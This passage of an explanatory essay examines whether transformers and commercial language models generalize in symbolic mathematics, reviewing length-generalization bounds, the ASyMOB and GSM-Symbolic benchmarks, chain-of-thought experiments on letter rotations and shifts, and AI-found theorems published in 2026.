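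No such formula can exist for C-RASP programs in general. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, answering a question from *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) about whether a sufficient training length can be computed from the size of the program. They turned equations in whole numbers into two-layer programs that accept some string exactly when the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution, so none can compute a sufficient training length for every program. For transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, a bound does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. These are worst-case results, and for one-layer programs that compare the numbers of a's and b's, the known bound grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program.

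*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) covers both the length and the number of training examples. For fixed-precision transformers, there is a length C such that any two networks that agree on all strings up to length C also agree on all longer strings. When the training strings are random, with length up to K and s different symbols, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to 1/a. Here, a is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s.

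If s = 2 and C = 15, then all 15 trials must succeed when K = 15, so a is 1/2¹⁵ and 1/a is 32,768. When K = 30, a is about 0.57 and 1/a is about 1.7. Doubling the length therefore cuts the required number of examples by a factor of almost 19,000. Below length 15, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples, because two different rules may still agree on every string.

These theorems describe learners that fit all their training data, but real models often don't. For example, Charton and Narayanan's base-32 Collatz model never learned to handle more than nine upward steps, although nearly 600,000 of its 300 million training examples required more than nine.

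## The same tests on general-purpose language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one task from one generator. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are usually also transformers that predict the next symbol, but developers train and use them differently, so a high score can mean something different.

Before any special training, a language model learns from books, web pages and code. People who write about integrals put factors in different orders, use letters for constants and leave expressions unsimplified, so the model is less likely to depend on the patterns in a single program's output. Retrieval is harder to rule out, though. Piotrowski and colleagues could search Lample and Charton's training data for near-copies of the test problems, but outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, whose training text may contain the test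 problems.

A language model can also write out a calculation before it answers. The integration model had to turn 30 cos(39x) into (10/13) sin(39x) without writing any intermediate steps, whereas a language model can first write 30/39, find the common divisor 3, and then write the answer. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. This makes a general procedure more feasible, but it also lets a model that has only partial rules combine them in long chains. As Shafiq and colleagues point out, nothing validates the steps, unlike in the system of Sharma and colleagues, where SymPy carried out each rule that the network chose.

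Developers then often use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more probable. Unlike in the integration model's training, any correct form of the answer can count. But rewarding the final answer also strengthens a shortcut whenever the shortcut happens to give the right result.

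Many language models can also write a program, run it and read the output. If SymPy does the integration, a correct answer shows that the model chose a suitable command, not that it can integrate.

Functions like those that gave the 2019 model trouble are now used as easy test items. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) uses 1,000 generated integrals, including those of functions such as a·cos(bx + c), that were intended to be simple enough for most small language models. But b is at most 15 in these functions, while Welleck and colleagues used constants up to 100.

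### Disguised integrals and limits

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, tested whether language models can still solve a problem after its appearance changes. They started from 100 university-level problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a large family of special functions. They then altered each problem in ways that leave the method of solution essentially the same. One of the originals asks for the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0. For small x, the expression in brackets is about 1 + x²/12, and raising this to the power 3/x² gives e^(1/4) in the limit. Here are some of its variants:

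| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) |
| Letters | A · (2 tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A·e^(C/4) |
| Numbers | 17 · (2 tan(91x/2)/(91x))^(3·57/(91x)²) | 17·e^(57/4) |
| Disguised 1 | (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3(sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx))/x²) | e^(1/4) |

Davis had said that two of these changes, letters and disguised 1s, were beyond the integration model. Shalyt and colleagues used five easy disguises and five hard ones, such as sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1)))/(Qx), and inserted one or several into a problem. This produced 35,368 problems. They graded the answers with SymPy, both by trying to simplify the difference from the reference answer to zero and by comparing the two at random values.

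These are some of the scores in percent, without code:

| Model | Original | Letters | Numbers | Disguised 1s | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
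| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| SymPy alone | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

The last column also includes 10,000 problems that test how much accuracy varies when only the numbers change. SymPy's 100% on the originals is expected, because Shalyt and colleagues used software like it to validate the problems they selected.

Average accuracy across all 13 models fell from 74.6% on the originals to 46.8% on all problems. Five of the models count twice in these averages because they were tested with and without code. The size of the drop depends on the mix of problems, more than half of which contain disguised 1s. With letters alone, the average is about 58%.

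The models could simplify each disguise on its own, so the weaker ones failed at combining steps they could do separately, as the integration model did with sums. Some changes that should make no difference also caused failures. Replacing every added letter with 1 leaves the original problem with a few superfluous symbols, yet in some cases this cut accuracy by half or more, which would not happen to a model with a general procedure.

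The three strongest models did much better, keeping 82 to 83% of their original score, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training to write long solutions may be a reason. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base network, but used reinforcement learning to train R1 to write long solutions. R1 solved 80.1% of the problems with disguised 1s, and V3 only 39.2%. A third DeepSeek model, which specialises in formal proofs, scored 39.8%, so additional mathematical training is not enough by itself. R1 and V3 also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning to write long solutions.

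Even the strongest models lost about 16 points. They may still have more general procedures than the weaker models, since some of their errors would be slips in handling ten-digit numbers or the very long expressions that the hard disguises produce.

To test the effect of having seen a problem before, Shalyt and colleagues put the original problem and its answer into the prompt for three of the weaker models. When the only change was to replace the added letters by 1, scores rose by 2, 27 and 43.5%. On variants with letters or three-digit numbers, they rose by only 2, 5.1 and 6.8%. The original answers therefore gave these models little help with the harder variants, and retrieving them is unlikely to explain most of the models' successes there.

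Earlier work concluded that language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Shalyt and colleagues extend that conclusion to symbolic mathematics, but they also credit the best models with strong generalization. Their results for the three leading models support the claim of strong generalization better. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

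Running code raised GPT-4o's overall score from 16.8 to 35.3%, but it didn't help the strongest models. O4-mini's score fell from 78.1 to 76.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 78.5 to 69.5%. A program that passes the whole problem to SymPy is limited by what SymPy can solve, and SymPy failed to recognise two of the five hard disguises as 1. It can work better for the model to simplify the problem before passing it to software. GPT-4o and conventional software each failed on the same integral, but Mathematica could finish the calculation when the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by a substitution first.

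### Word problems with new numbers and extra clauses

Shalyt and colleagues extended a conclusion drawn from a test of school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported that accuracy fell on the new versions. Accuracy also varied between sets of 100 problems, by more than 12 percentage points for one model and about 15 for another. They took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance can produce as much. If a student has an 80% chance of solving each problem, scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points.

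Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again, using statistics that account for the 50 versions of a question being related. Only eight models did significantly worse on the new versions. These versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied this. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for the larger numbers, the drop remained significant in only four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, had no significant drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. For two others, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

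The other 12 models may also have been affected, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily miss statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic failures should not count as reasoning errors. But trouble with larger numbers is still evidence about the four explanations, because a partial rule for arithmetic would be expected to produce it.

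Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on problems with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause did not generally prevent the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from problems in which every number matters. This would be a regularity in the training data that comes from how people write exercises rather than from a generator.

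*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports repeating this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original questions with extra clauses were never public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Across all 945, the original drop in accuracy reappeared. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On these, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

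The post concludes that the models had made reasonable guesses about ambiguous questions. Some of the discarded clauses do change the problem, such as a correction that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three. But the filter also removed the remark that the same bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season, which a careful reader would ignore. If the judging model tends to make the same mistakes as the models under test, it will discard the questions they get wrong. A second judge kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, again with no significant drop, so shared mistakes are less likely to be the whole explanation. The result is good evidence that current models can ignore plainly irrelevant information, but weaker evidence that ambiguity caused all the original failures.

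### Do written steps work on unfamiliar problems?

Researchers who test commercial models can't control what was in the training data. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues therefore trained language models from scratch on an artificial task that used two operations on strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model had to apply two operations in a row and write down the result of each.

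On new words with familiar combinations, every solution was fully correct. The researchers then trained a model on rotation twice, rotation followed by shift, and shift followed by rotation, and tested it on two shifts. It got the first step right every time, but the final answer in only 0.01% of cases. This may be because, in every training example that began with a shift, a rotation came next. A model that has learned to rotate after a shift will turn APPLE into PPLEA and then into CCYRN, whereas the correct answer is PLEAP. The model had also seen a shift as the second step, but only after a rotation. So it could write out its steps and still depend on a pattern in the training data.

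Zhao and colleagues also trained a model only on rotation followed by shift, then asked it to shift first and rotate second. It always wrote the wrong intermediate step but still gave the right answer, because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. So a model's written steps can differ from the requested procedure even when its answer is correct.

Some of their other tests are less informative. Models scored 0% when the problem used an operation that was absent from training, but no learner could infer the meaning of an unfamiliar command. The researchers also prove an upper limit on the error, which rises with the difference between the training and test distributions. If the two have no problems in common, the limit is so high that it allows any error rate, including zero, so the theorem doesn't predict failure. When the researchers added the new kind of problem to the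 training data, a share of only 0.015% was enough for the models to quickly learn to solve it, much as a few barrier functions had been enough for Alfarano and colleagues' models.

Sean Goedecke objects that this task is computation rather than reasoning, because it offers no choice between approaches. Models that write long solutions often reject an idea and try another, but they have no reason to do this when rotating letters. He also considers the model too small. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in models with up to 14 billion weights, which weakens his objection about size but not the one about the task. Still, a system with a general procedure for combining operations should be able to combine two shifts, whether or not that counts as reasoning.

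*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports a case where written steps did carry over to harder problems. A small transformer had to follow a chain of 12 points and was rewarded only for the right final answer. The training problems needed at most four steps, yet the network also learned to solve problems that needed up to 11. This result is compatible with that of Zhao and colleagues, because the longer problems repeat a step the network already knows, while their test required a new combination. The full title adds that the method works only with the right data, which the theory measures by the share of training examples that need few steps.

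### New theorems in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended.

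OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten separate results that a model found at a total cost of roughly $2,000. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved, so it would reject a step with the wrong sign.

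These results show that the 2019 model's failures don't set a limit for later systems. Its error in integrating −33 revealed a gap in what one network had learned from one kind of data, without any written steps. But the later successes aren't evidence that the 2019 model had learned general rules. Even networks with the same design can use different procedures, as the experiments on modular addition showed, and the 2019 model differs from the later systems in almost every other respect. The simple arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B also don't show how a newer model arrives at a long proof.

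A checked proof of an open problem is a different kind of evidence from a held-out score. No solution was known, so the model could not have retrieved one, although it may have adapted known techniques, as mathematicians do. Statistical features, such as the number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem, are also little help in producing a long argument in which every step is valid. The checker examines the whole argument, whereas most held-out tests examine only the answer.

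Even so, we can't tell from the proof how the model found it. A system may write many wrong proofs and keep the one that passes, just as the integration model could solve an equation by getting one of fifty candidates right. A general procedure, meaning a method that is right on every valid input, can't explain success across all of mathematics, because no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement. Mathematicians don't have such a procedure either. The best explanation for the new theorems is that the model has many partial rules and can combine them in ways not found in its training data.

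They also don't measure reliability. The 372 problems are about 9% of those OpenAI gave the model, and some of the manuscripts report only partial progress. A held-out score, by contrast, estimates how often a model succeeds on a defined kind of problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's contributions to research up to July 2026 as an "existence proof", which correctly describes what individual successes can establish. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* combines features of both kinds of evidence. It is a collection of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. A model can't have learned the answers in advance, and because the problems are listed before a model attempts them, readers can see the model's failures as well as its successes.
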